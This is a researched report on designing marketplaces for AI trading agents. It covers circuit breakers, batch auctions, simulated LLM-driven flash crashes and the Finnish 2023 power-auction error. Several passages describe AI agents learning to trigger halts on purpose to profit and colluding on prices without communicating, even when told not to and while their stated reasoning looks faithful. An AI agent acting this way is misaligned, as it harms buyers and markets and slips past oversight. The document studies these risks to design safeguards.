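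An agent could also cause a halt on purpose. Suppose a part is worth $10 and its price usually recovers after a halt. The agent sells 100 parts at an average of $9.50 to trigger a halt, losing $50. It then buys 1,000 at $9.20 in the reopening auction and resells them at $10, gaining $800. It might learn to do this by trial and error without anyone instructing it to manipulate the market, much as pricing agents can learn to collude.

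Aldridge and colleagues suggest that triggers might take account of the flow of orders, the number of orders available to trade against and signs of coordination between agents. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a theoretical model that a trigger based on volatility reduces the magnet effect. A trigger based on missing buy orders could have detected the Flash Crash, when more than 99% of buy orders disappeared from the E-mini. But an agent might learn to set off that trigger too, by withdrawing its own orders.

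Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to exploit at first, but agents could work it out from past halts, and honest traders couldn't plan for it. Varying the length of the reopening auction is more practical, because an agent can't be sure of placing an order at the last moment. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) notes that the auctions after trading suspensions in London in 2011 already varied in length. The operator can also check who profits from each halt, and suspend an agent that repeatedly helps to cause one and then buys at the restart.

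## Choosing between continuous trading and batch auctions

A marketplace that restarts with an auction after a halt could also use auctions all day. Doing so would reduce the advantage of arriving first, but one agent's mistake could change the price for everyone in the batch.

### One price for everyone

Suppose a marketplace receives these orders for a $10 part within five minutes. Each order is for 100 parts.

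| Buyer | Highest price | Seller | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | $15.00 | Seller 1 | $9.70 |
| Wholesaler | $10.20 | Seller 2 | $10.00 |
| Repair shop | $9.80 | Seller 3 | $10.40 |
| | | Seller 4 | $11.00 |
| | | Seller 5 | $13.00 |
| | | Seller 6 | $16.00 |

As in a reopening auction, the venue looks for the price at which the most parts can trade. At $9.80, all three buyers want parts but only Seller 1 will sell. At $10.40, three sellers will sell but only the factory will buy. At any price from $10.00 to $10.20, two buyers and two sellers can trade 200 parts. If the venue's rule is to choose the lowest such price, both buyers pay $10.00 and both sellers receive it.

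The factory would have paid up to $15.00. If the venue keeps orders secret until it clears them, no seller can find out that limit and quote it, so the factory's agent can safely state the most it would pay.

Now suppose another agent needs 40 parts but types an extra zero and orders 400, with a limit of $20. In continuous trading, if the sellers' offers are already in the book and the faulty agent arrives last, the factory has already taken the offer at $9.70 and the wholesaler the one at $10.00, so the faulty agent takes the remaining four offers. In the batch, the factory and the faulty agent together want 500 parts, and the price has to reach $13 before sellers will supply that many.

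| | Continuous trading | Batch auction |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent, 400 parts | $5,040, at prices from $10.40 to $16.00 | $5,200, all at $13.00 |
| Factory, 100 parts | $970 | $1,300 |
| Wholesaler, 100 parts | $1,000 | Buys nothing |
| Repair shop | Buys nothing | Buys nothing |

Either way, the faulty agent pays well over the usual $4,000, mostly for parts it doesn't need. In continuous trading, it alone bears the cost of the mistake. In the batch auction, the factory also pays $300 more than it would have without the faulty order, and the wholesaler gets no parts. A mistaken offer in Finland's power auction in November 2023 also moved the price for the whole market, but downward.

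In continuous trading, the outcome depends on who arrives first. If the faulty agent had come first, it would have bought the four cheapest lots for $4,110, and the factory would have had to pay $13 or wait for new sellers. Continuous trading therefore protects people who trade before a faulty agent arrives, but not those who come after it.

In a batch auction, a limit on one agent also protects the other buyers. If the faulty agent's principal had capped its bids at $12, the auction price could not have risen above $12, because too few buyers would have bid more. Venues that run batch auctions so have good reason to require price and size limits from every principal.

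### The race to be first

The best-known case for batch auctions is *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015), which argues that continuous trading lets traders profit from speed even when nobody has private information.

Suppose a dealer offers shares at $10.00, and public news then raises their value to $10.10. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while other firms rush to buy at the old price, which traders call sniping. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so someone has to be first. If N equally fast firms see the news together, and one of them is the dealer, the chance that a sniper beats the dealer is

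(N − 1)/N

With five firms, the dealer has an 80% chance of losing 10 cents a share, even though it did nothing wrong. To cover such losses, dealers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, which passes the cost on to ordinary investors. Each firm also has to keep buying faster equipment, or its rivals will snipe its offers more often.

In a batch auction, the dealer has until the end of the interval to withdraw the old offer. If the dealer doesn't, the snipers have to outbid one another, which pushes the price toward $10.10 and leaves them little profit. Being faster helps only when the news arrives just before the auction. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching should attract more orders near the going price and so make very brief crashes less likely.

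These races are hard to measure because ordinary market data leaves out the losers, whose orders never trade. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message to and from the London Stock Exchange on the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

Stocks of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races each per day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of random delays in the exchange's computers. Six firms won 82% of the races.

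An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that race profits equaled 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of trading volume outside races. Investors paid just over 3 basis points in trading costs, so eliminating the races would cut those costs by about 17%.

The 17% is an estimate of what batching could save, not a result from a market that adopted it. It assumes that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors. The measurements come from a single exchange more than ten years ago. Agents that take several seconds to write an offer will not have races that last millionths of a second. But if some agents reply in two seconds and others in two minutes, a rule that rewards the first reply can create the same incentive to compete on speed.

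### Taiwan's experience

Taiwan ran its stock market on batch auctions until 2020. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 in four steps. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the shorter intervals improved overall market quality, based on several measures of efficiency, liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price) and stability. Aldridge notes that the results for efficiency alone were mixed.

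On March 23, 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading. The exchange said it had been the only major market still using batch auctions throughout regular trading (Taipei Times, 2020). It expected the change to make trading more efficient and give investors more information before they traded.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied the 100 largest Taiwanese companies before and after the switch from batch auctions to continuous trading. They compared each with a similar company in South Korea, where the trading system did not change.

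Before the switch, buying and then selling $10,000 of shares cost an average of about $22.40. Of this, $4.66 covered dealers' losses when the price moved against them in the 15 seconds after a trade, and about $17.73 covered their other costs and profits. After the switch, the total rose to $23.50, with $8.43 covering those losses and $15.07 covering other costs and profits. With the Korean comparison and other adjustments, Indriawan and colleagues estimated that dealers' losses rose by 36.4% and total trading costs by 5.1%.

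The increase in dealers' losses supports the theory that continuous trading leads to more sniping. Total costs rose less than those losses, which shows that continuous trading also has benefits, perhaps because dealers can sell unwanted shares sooner. For the least traded third of the sample, the two effects canceled out. Measures of how quickly prices reflected information gave mixed results.

Trading volume also rose, probably because of the extra sniping. Exchanges earn more when volume rises, so they may prefer continuous trading even when it costs investors more. An agent marketplace that charges a commission on each sale could face the same conflict of interest.

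Other researchers viewed the switch more favorably. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) found higher volume, narrower gaps between bids and offers and more stable prices, using Hong Kong for comparison. Citadel Securities is a large market maker, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Aldridge also cites a 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang, in which continuous trading significantly improved liquidity and price efficiency for small and medium-sized companies. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in smaller stocks.

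These results are partly compatible because Indriawan and colleagues studied only the largest companies, where sniping is most common. The results suggest that batching may help less with goods that rarely trade, which make up much of what AI agents buy. However, the switch coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and a comparison with South Korea or Hong Kong cannot completely separate the effects of the two.

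### Europe's auctions borrow their prices

In Europe, batch auctions run alongside continuous trading. They quickly gained market share after new EU trading rules took effect in 2018, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, investigated whether traders were using them to avoid limits on hidden trading.

Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on frequent batch auctions under MiFID II* (2019) lists four common features that ESMA's review identified: the auctions were short, showed little information before trading, often let a broker match its own clients' orders, and set prices within the best bid and offer elsewhere. As noted earlier, almost all the orders tracked prices from other venues. Aldridge adds that about 80% traded exactly halfway between the best bid and the best offer in the continuous market. ESMA (2019) said it would issue guidance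 on how the auctions determine their prices.

Europe's auctions are therefore weak evidence about how well a batch auction can find a price by itself. Taiwan's are better evidence because they had to set the price. A batch market for office supplies could use prices from a busy online marketplace, but one for unusual machine parts would need enough buyers and sellers in each batch to produce a sensible price.

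Delays also discourage some people from trading. In Aldridge's simulation, 39.9% of traders took part in a batch auction and 43.6% in a continuous market with a public order book. The continuous market produced 52% more total benefit. A continuous market with a hidden order book did better still, but Aldridge's firm is developing such a design and so has a commercial interest in that result.

### When AI agents take the first offer

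Speed can matter even when agents aren't racing to trade on news. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and Arizona State University tested this in a simulated market where AI agents bought meals and home repairs from other AI agents.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave each customer's agent a request, such as a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, and told it to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. The agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive proposals and pay for one. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

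The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller models with downloadable weights. When a perfect search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third.

Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly. The weakest effect was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some tests.

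The paper's summary says speed had this advantage over quality, but the experiment doesn't show that the later proposals were better. If two restaurants offer the same meal at the same price, the customer loses nothing by accepting the first offer. The result is still worrying, because an agent that stops at the first acceptable offer will miss any better one that arrives later.

Suppose a buying agent asks three suppliers for 200 parts. The first replies after two seconds at $10.80 each, the second after 20 seconds at $10.10, and the third after four minutes at $9.90. An agent that takes the first offer pays $2,160. If the marketplace collects offers for five minutes and then shows them all together, the agent can pay $1,980. Suppliers would also have more reason to cut prices than to speed up their replies. Sealed tenders in procurement already work this way.

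The Magentic Marketplace experiments didn't include a market that held offers back, so they don't show that batching would work. Batching could also lead agents to choose offers by their position in the list. Given a list of three identical businesses, one small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. Shuffling the offers for each buyer would keep any one seller from always benefiting, but it wouldn't make the agent choose well.

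Showing too many offers might also leave customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A marketplace could have ordinary software remove offers that don't meet the requirements and sort the rest by price, so the AI model has only a few to compare.

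Newer models in the experiment weren't consistently less biased toward the first proposal. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more biased than GPT-4.1, an older model. All these models are now well behind the best available, and later ones may behave differently. The GPT-5.4 traders that Struski and colleagues tested often held out too long, which is almost the opposite problem. The two results aren't directly comparable, because those traders were bidding in an open auction instead of choosing among proposals. A marketplace should therefore test the models its users run, and repeat the test when those models change.

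### How long the interval should be

A longer interval reduces the advantage of speed but makes everyone wait. Suppose news arrives at random and the fastest agents react to it δ minutes before the others. With an auction every T minutes, their head start matters only if the news arrives in the last δ minutes, which happens a fraction δ/T of the time. If an order would lose L dollars on average when speed always mattered, and each minute of waiting costs w dollars, the expected cost per order is

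L × δ/T + w × T/2

Here T/2 is the average wait. The total is lowest when

T = √(2Lδ/w)

For example, let the head start be 30 seconds, the loss $20 and the cost of waiting 10 cents a minute:

| Interval | Loss to faster agents | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10.00 | $0.05 | $10.05 |
| 5 minutes | $2.00 | $0.25 | $2.25 |
| 14 minutes | $0.71 | $0.70 | $1.41 |
| 60 minutes | $0.17 | $3.00 | $3.17 |

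The best interval is about 14 minutes. If waiting cost $10 a minute, the best interval would be about 85 seconds. A designer will rarely know these numbers precisely, but in this table an interval somewhat too long costs much less than one far too short.

In a model by Du and Zhu, which Aldridge summarizes, the best auction schedule also depends on how often and how predictably news changes the good's value. If news comes at fixed times, such as a weekly price list, auctions should match those times. If news is unpredictable, auctions should be much more frequent than the news, so that traders can respond promptly.

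Very short batch intervals may change little. In *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan (2022) took orders from a continuous stock market and calculated how they would have traded in batches. One-second batches produced almost the same trades and prices as continuous trading, while one-minute batches made price crashes significantly less severe. But the calculations reused the original orders, and traders would probably have placed different ones in a batch auction. Jagannathan also notes that batch auctions have not caught on despite their apparent advantages, and calls for market experiments to find out why.

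A batch must also stay open long enough to attract competition. If a product gets only two orders an hour, a five-minute batch will usually be empty or contain a single order. The venue could instead wait until it has, say, three sellers, or until a deadline passes.

### Checks before the auction clears

In continuous trading, the venue has to check each order without seeing later ones, whereas a batch auction lets it examine all the orders in a batch together before anyone pays. A five-second batch leaves time only for software checks, while an hour may be enough to ask a principal whether an order is genuine.

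In the example with six sellers, the venue could calculate a provisional price of $13 and compare it with the usual $10. It could then recalculate the price, leaving out one order at a time. Removing the order for 400 parts would bring the price back to $10, so the venue could hold that order and ask the agent's principal to confirm it. The factory and the wholesaler could still buy at $10. If the principal confirmed, the venue could put the order into the next batch and tell sellers that a large buyer was coming.

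This test works less well when many agents share a mistake. If 50 agents each order 100 parts in error, removing any one of them barely changes the price. But the venue can see that buyers want 5,000 parts instead of the usual 300, and it can delay the auction while it contacts a few principals. In continuous trading, the first agents would have bought every available part before the pattern became clear.

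Principals and agents can use the interval too. A principal who gets a summary of each open order can cancel a wrong item. *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation* (2025) finds in a theoretical model that banning cancellations harms market quality, and that batch auctions make trading easier but prices more volatile.

If agents can cancel orders freely and the venue publishes a provisional price, a selling agent could post a large fake buy order to raise that price, wait for real buyers to increase their bids, then cancel at the last second. To prevent this, the venue could keep the provisional price secret or refuse cancellations in the final minute unless a principal reports an error. Taiwan published the volume traded and the unfilled orders near the going price only after each auction cleared.

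## Testing the rules with simulated AI agents

A rule that seems sensible may fail once hundreds of AI agents respond to it, and discovering this in a live market is expensive. Designers can first test the rule in a simulated market, where they can repeat the same crisis many times and mistakes cost nobody money.

### The test procedure

The designer first asks the AI models what they would do in many situations, such as a falling price or an alarming news report, and records how often each model buys, sells or waits. They then fill a simulated market with ordinary traders and agents that buy, sell or wait at the recorded rates. Finally, the designer subjects this market to a shock, first with no rules and then with one rule at a time.

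Paired runs have the same random price movements and the same shock, so any difference between them comes from the rule. The designer also needs enough runs to catch rare failures. If a market never crashes in 50 runs, its true crash rate could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

Wang and Saxena followed this procedure in the simulated stock market mentioned earlier. They tested each of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) in 108 situations, three times per situation. The model always had 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold.

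After a false headline about the company, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold their whole holding. Without a headline, Luna never traded. If its shares had already lost money, DeepSeek tended to sell after a steep price fall, and did so 89% of the time after a 6% fall. Gemini sometimes did too, but it often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares.

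### How a few hundred agents crashed the market

The simulated market traded one stock, with a true value of $100, for one hour. Each second, the price moved by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where λ is the effect of one share on the price. It started at 0.04 cents and could rise fivefold when prices became volatile, much as orders become scarce in a real crisis. Value traders, who knew the true value, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price was below $100.

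Wang and Saxena tested three shocks. The false headline barely moved the price by itself. A program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes pushed the price down 2.6%. The price has to fall about $2.50 before the value traders will buy that many shares. The largest shock, a faster sale of 220,000 shares, pushed the price down 9.2%, roughly as far as in the 2010 Flash Crash.

They then added as many as 800 AI agents and did 50 paired runs for each setting. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. With 400 agents, their combined holdings equaled the number of shares the ten-minute program sold, but after the headline they tried to sell nearly all of them within four minutes. Selling that fast would push the price down almost $6 even if λ never rose.

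Wang and Saxena counted any price drop to at least 5% below the true value as a flash crash. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused one in every run, whichever model the agents used. The price recovered within minutes, but with 400 agents the investors still lost 5.2% of their holdings because their agents had sold near the bottom.

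The models differed more when the shock came from outside. The 9.2% crash deepened to 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and to 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents. Luna agents made no difference because they didn't react to prices alone.

### One rule at a time

Wang and Saxena tested three rules that work outside the AI model. An automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually fast within one minute. A hard loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, and caps its holding at 300 shares. A confirmation rule lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source reports the same news. They also tested the exchanges' LULD pause.

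The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Rule in force | False headline | Ten-minute sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| LULD | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Confirmation | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
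| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The confirmation rule stopped the agents from reacting to the headline but did nothing when they were reacting to prices. It also has to work nearly every time. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

The loss limit kept agents from making the outside crash worse. It worked less well against the headline because agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of the headline runs still crashed.

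LULD paused trading about twice in each outside crash, which helped somewhat. But it never started a pause in the 300 headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the band followed the price down.

A rule run by an exchange might still be able to stop such a crash. The freeze was far more sensitive than LULD, triggering after a fall of three standard deviations of normal one-minute price changes (roughly 0.2% in this market) rather than about 5%. The freeze also stopped only the AI agents, so the value traders could keep buying. A fairer comparison would include an exchange-wide halt with an equally sensitive trigger.

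### Stop the agent, but don't make it sell

A stop-loss, which is common in investing, sells an agent's shares instead of only stopping it from trading. This seems safer because it gets the investor out of a falling stock.

With stop-losses set at the same 3%, the price in this market fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first forced sales pushed the price down to other agents' limits, which triggered more sales. The freeze didn't help, because the broker carried out the forced sales without going through the agents. All 150 runs of the outside crash ended in collapse even with the freeze in force.

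Anyone who uses a buying agent should take the same care with rules that sell goods automatically. If a hundred firms' agents resell surplus parts whenever the price drops 3%, one firm's clearance sale could lower the price enough to trigger all the others. A rule that only blocks new purchases can't start such a chain of sales.

### False halts and staggered timing

A sensitive trigger also stops trading when nothing is wrong. In an hour without a shock, 400 DeepSeek agents set off the freeze 0.6 times on average. Gemini agents, which trade more, set it off 2.4 times, so ten-minute freezes could take up 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the trigger from three standard deviations to five cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. The freeze and the loss limit together still kept each crash within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

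The cap on holdings had a drawback too. With the freeze and the loss limit in force, trading by Gemini agents fell from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings per calm hour, mainly because each agent already held the maximum of 300 shares and couldn't buy more. Raising the cap to 600 shares brought trading back to 9.8% and hardly changed the protection.

Spreading out the agents' decisions also helps, but less as the number of agents grows. When each agent worked to its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%, but in 97% of runs with 600 agents. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented the crash with 200 agents but not with 400. Faster agents made the outside crash worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute, it became a fall of 35.9%.

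A marketplace could therefore ask agents to spread out their orders, but it would still need a limit for times when too many of them order the same thing.

### How far the results carry over

The simulated agents were much simpler than real ones. Most drew their decisions from a table of measured probabilities instead of calling an AI model. Wang and Saxena checked this shortcut by letting Luna make live decisions after the headline, and the market crashed as often as before (in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all 5 runs with 400).

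Other results depended more on the sample because each probability came from only nine answers. With 800 Gemini agents, the share of ten-minute sales that turned into crashes ranged from 0% to 100% when Wang and Saxena resampled those answers. The main results were much more stable because the models nearly always sold.

The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on the market's depth. The simulated stock was thinly traded, and in a market ten times deeper it took about ten times as many agents. The simulation had only one stock, so agents couldn't move their money elsewhere or spread a crash to other stocks.

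The fixed true value is a bigger simplification. The value traders always knew it and never ran out of money, so the price was sure to recover once the agents stopped selling. In a real crash, buyers may not know what a stock is worth and may leave, as many did in 2010. Wang and Saxena also tested bad news that cut the true value by 8%, but the value traders were still there to move the price to the new value. Without rules, the agents pushed the price about 10% below that value, while the freeze and loss limit kept it within 0.1%.

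In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a market without such traders. In most sessions, 20 agents using the same model traded a share over 20 rounds of a batch auction. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 a round and cash earned 5% interest, so the share's value was always 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14. The agents knew the odds of each dividend, yet price bubbles still formed in some sessions. The bubbles were smaller when the agents' instructions were designed to suppress particular trading biases and larger when the instructions encouraged those biases. A test should therefore use the instructions that agents will have in the real market.

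Economist Itay Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that simulations of AI agents are more trustworthy than laboratory experiments on people, because the agents cannot tell a simulation from a real market. That is reasonable for simple learning programs that start with no knowledge, but a language model may recognize a famous event from its training. Gemini sold far less often on a well-known false report from 2013 than on the same report with one name changed, so testers should invent new events.

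They also shouldn't use AI agents to stand in for human customers or suppliers. Struski and colleagues concluded that prices in markets of AI traders approached the competitive level less reliably than in markets of people.

### Simulating advertising or procurement

Paired runs would work just as well for advertising or procurement, but most of the simulated market would have to change. An advertising slot or a batch of parts has no single true value, so each buyer would need its own value and budget, and no value trader would correct a bad price.

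In an advertising simulation, slots would have to expire within moments and sales reports arrive late. The shock might be a faulty report that an advertisement produced no sales, or far more than it really did. The designer would measure wasted spending and the number of good bids that each rule blocked.

A procurement simulation needs product descriptions that agents can misread, suppliers with limited stock, and delivery dates. Suppose 100 agents normally buy 200 parts each from suppliers that have 30,000 in stock. If a false report of a shortage leads every agent to order 600, total demand rises to 60,000 and many buyers will go without. If each principal limits its agent to 250 parts a day, total demand is at most 25,000 and everyone can buy.

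The simulation would show what the agents do next, such as trying another marketplace, raising their bids or coming back every day for another 250. It should let them search and exchange messages, as in the Magentic Marketplace experiments, and let suppliers change their prices in response. A false halt would delay deliveries, so the designer would need to know how long each buyer can wait. Records of past orders could supply realistic quantities, prices and deadlines.

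### A slow harm that crash tests miss

A simulated market can pass every crash test while its sellers learn to overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the classic demonstration. In it, two simple pricing programs competed repeatedly using a method called Q-learning. Each program kept a table of estimated profits for every possible price in every situation, and updated the table after each round. It chose from 15 prices and stored only the previous round, so the table had 3,375 entries.

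Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a single monopolist. The programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9 without exchanging any messages. If one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. Programs with no memory could not punish a price cut in this way, and they priced almost competitively.

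Language models do this much faster than the programs, which took about 850,000 rounds in a typical setting, slow enough to raise doubts that it would matter in practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 sellers in a similar market and told them to maximize long-run profit. Prices were well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. A later version of the paper found the same with GPT-5.2.

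Small changes in wording affected the agents' prices. Instructions that stressed profit led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned selling more by undercutting the competitor. An agent also charged more when the researchers inserted a note about avoiding a price war into its plans.

Traders can also gain by competing less. Normally, those with private information about an asset compete to use it, which moves the price and reduces their profits. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated trading programs with such information, and the programs learned to trade on it less aggressively.

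Goldstein explains that the programs reached this outcome in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, they learned that aggressive trading would provoke retaliation. When noise was high, they gave up on aggressive strategies after a few bad experiences, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". In a second study, more advanced programs learned to push a rising price too high and sell to traders who were following the trend.

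A slow price rise can escape both halts and moving bands. In the market that Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues used, if a product costs $1 to make, two competing sellers would charge about $1.47 and a monopolist about $1.93. A price rising one cent a round would go from the competitive level to the monopoly level in 46 rounds. A fixed band of 20% around $1.47 would stop it at $1.76, but a real venue rarely knows the competitive price.

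### What makes collusion more or less likely

Using different AI models does not reliably reduce collusion among sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four inexpensive models in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Δ was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing from collusion, but only because their prices rose above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. Mixed markets were no less collusive on average, and only the market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

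Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Two patient sellers that used the same open model charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one seller cared only about immediate profit and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. The markup rose to 36% with three sellers but fell to 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

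The two studies used different models and gave them different information, so their results don't directly contradict each other. They do suggest that a marketplace can't tell whether its sellers are competing by counting the AI companies whose models they use.

The information sellers see may matter more. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents kept prices high when they set a new price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. Prices moved toward competitive levels when agents worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally. An audit therefore has to test the whole system a seller uses, not just its model and instructions. A marketplace could also stop showing sellers one another's prices, though sellers might still find them by posing as buyers.

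Instructions are a weak defense against collusion. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents colluded more steadily when another AI process had tuned their instructions for profit, and they continued to do so in new markets. Lee also summarizes an experiment from *Institutional AI* (2026) in which telling agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the agents did.

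A marketplace also cannot rely on reading the agents' written reasoning. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found that the one whose reasoning most accurately reflected how it set prices still charged more than the competitive level. Goldstein adds that regulators usually look for communication or intent, and these agents may have neither.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but Lee cites a study of German gas stations that supports it. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

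A crash test that lasts one simulated hour could easily miss such a slow rise, so the designer should also run the sellers' agents against one another for several hundred rounds and calculate Δ. This is possible because the competitive price is known in a simulation. Repeating the test with more sellers, or with rivals' prices hidden, would show whether either change lowers prices.

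## Energy markets: where these rules already operate

Power markets have used batch auctions, price limits and emergency suspensions for years, often with software placing the orders. Their record shows how such rules work when real money is at stake and mistakes happen, and what changes when a market trades something people cannot go without for even a few minutes.

### How electricity trading works

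Power plants have to generate electricity at almost exactly the moment people use it. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down slightly, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal level (50 hertz in Europe). When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. If it moves too far either way, plants disconnect to protect themselves, and these disconnections can spread and cause a blackout.

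Most of the planning happens in a day-ahead auction. Producers and buyers submit orders for each period of the following day, and the auction sets one price per period in each area. European exchanges pool their orders in a shared calculation that accounts for how much power the lines between areas can carry.

Forecasts change overnight, so firms can adjust in the intraday market, which mostly uses continuous trading. Suppose a wind farm has sold 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) for the hour from 6 p.m., but the wind drops and it now expects to produce 40. It can buy the missing 10 from another producer. If it doesn't, the grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network, has to buy the electricity in the balancing market and charge the wind farm for it.

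Prices can fall below zero, because some plants would rather pay buyers for a few hours than shut down and restart.

### The Finnish error of November 23, 2023

Kinect Energy, a Nordic subsidiary of the US company World Kinect, meant to buy electricity in Finland for Friday, November 24. Instead, it offered to sell electricity in every hour of the day, at an average of 5,787 megawatts (MW). According to the company's explanation, reported by the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset, a human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by 1,000, and a stand-in trader who didn't know this sent the offer to the exchange, Nord Pool. The regulator withheld many details of the explanation as trade secrets. An official at the industry's trade body wondered whether someone had confused kilowatts with megawatts.

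By that winter, Finland's wind turbines together had never produced more than about 6,000 MW. Kinect's offer equaled about half of Finland's expected generation, and its price was −€500 per MWh, the lowest the auction allowed. Kinect had in effect placed a market order to sell, because it had agreed to pay buyers up to €500 for every MWh they took. The Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023), a note from Finland to other EU governments, describes the offer's consequences.

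The Finnish price for Friday averaged −€203.40 and stayed at −€500 for the ten hours from 2 p.m. to midnight, according to Argus' *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023). Traders had expected about €60. During those hours, sellers offered more electricity at that price than buyers wanted, so the auction accepted only part of each offer, and real power plants lost sales to wind farm output that didn't exist.

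On paper, Finland had enough electricity for Friday, but about half of it did not exist, and the plants that could replace it had no buyers. The Finnish government thought the country would have been far short of electricity for half the day if the plants' owners had followed the auction result and shut them down, or if Kinect had abandoned its commitments.

Fingrid, the grid operator, asked Nord Pool to rerun the auction. The exchanges refused, and the result stood. Fingrid then asked producers to offer their plants again in the intraday market and told Kinect to start buying. It also asked the public to ignore the low prices and use electricity as they would on a normal Friday (Fingrid, *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices and no price steer*, 2023). Bloomberg's *Trader error causes huge plunge in Finnish power prices* (2023) reported that Fingrid planned to buy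 some electricity itself and that there was no intraday trading from Finland toward Sweden that Friday.

The producers cooperated. By the time Argus published its report on Friday, firms had traded 108.1 gigawatt-hours in the intraday market for that day, more than eleven times Thursday's total. Kinect bought back almost everything it had sold. Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) reported that afternoon that the control room was working almost as it would on a normal weekday.

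It is less clear how close Finland came to a blackout. Fingrid said the error had threatened the stability of the system. But Maarit Uusitalo, a Fingrid manager, said in Montel's podcast *Finland's Black Friday* that the plants were still there and that Fingrid had not really worried about having enough power. It was more worried about not knowing what would happen on Friday, because it uses the auction result as its first plan for which plants will run.

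### What the guardrails bounded, and who paid

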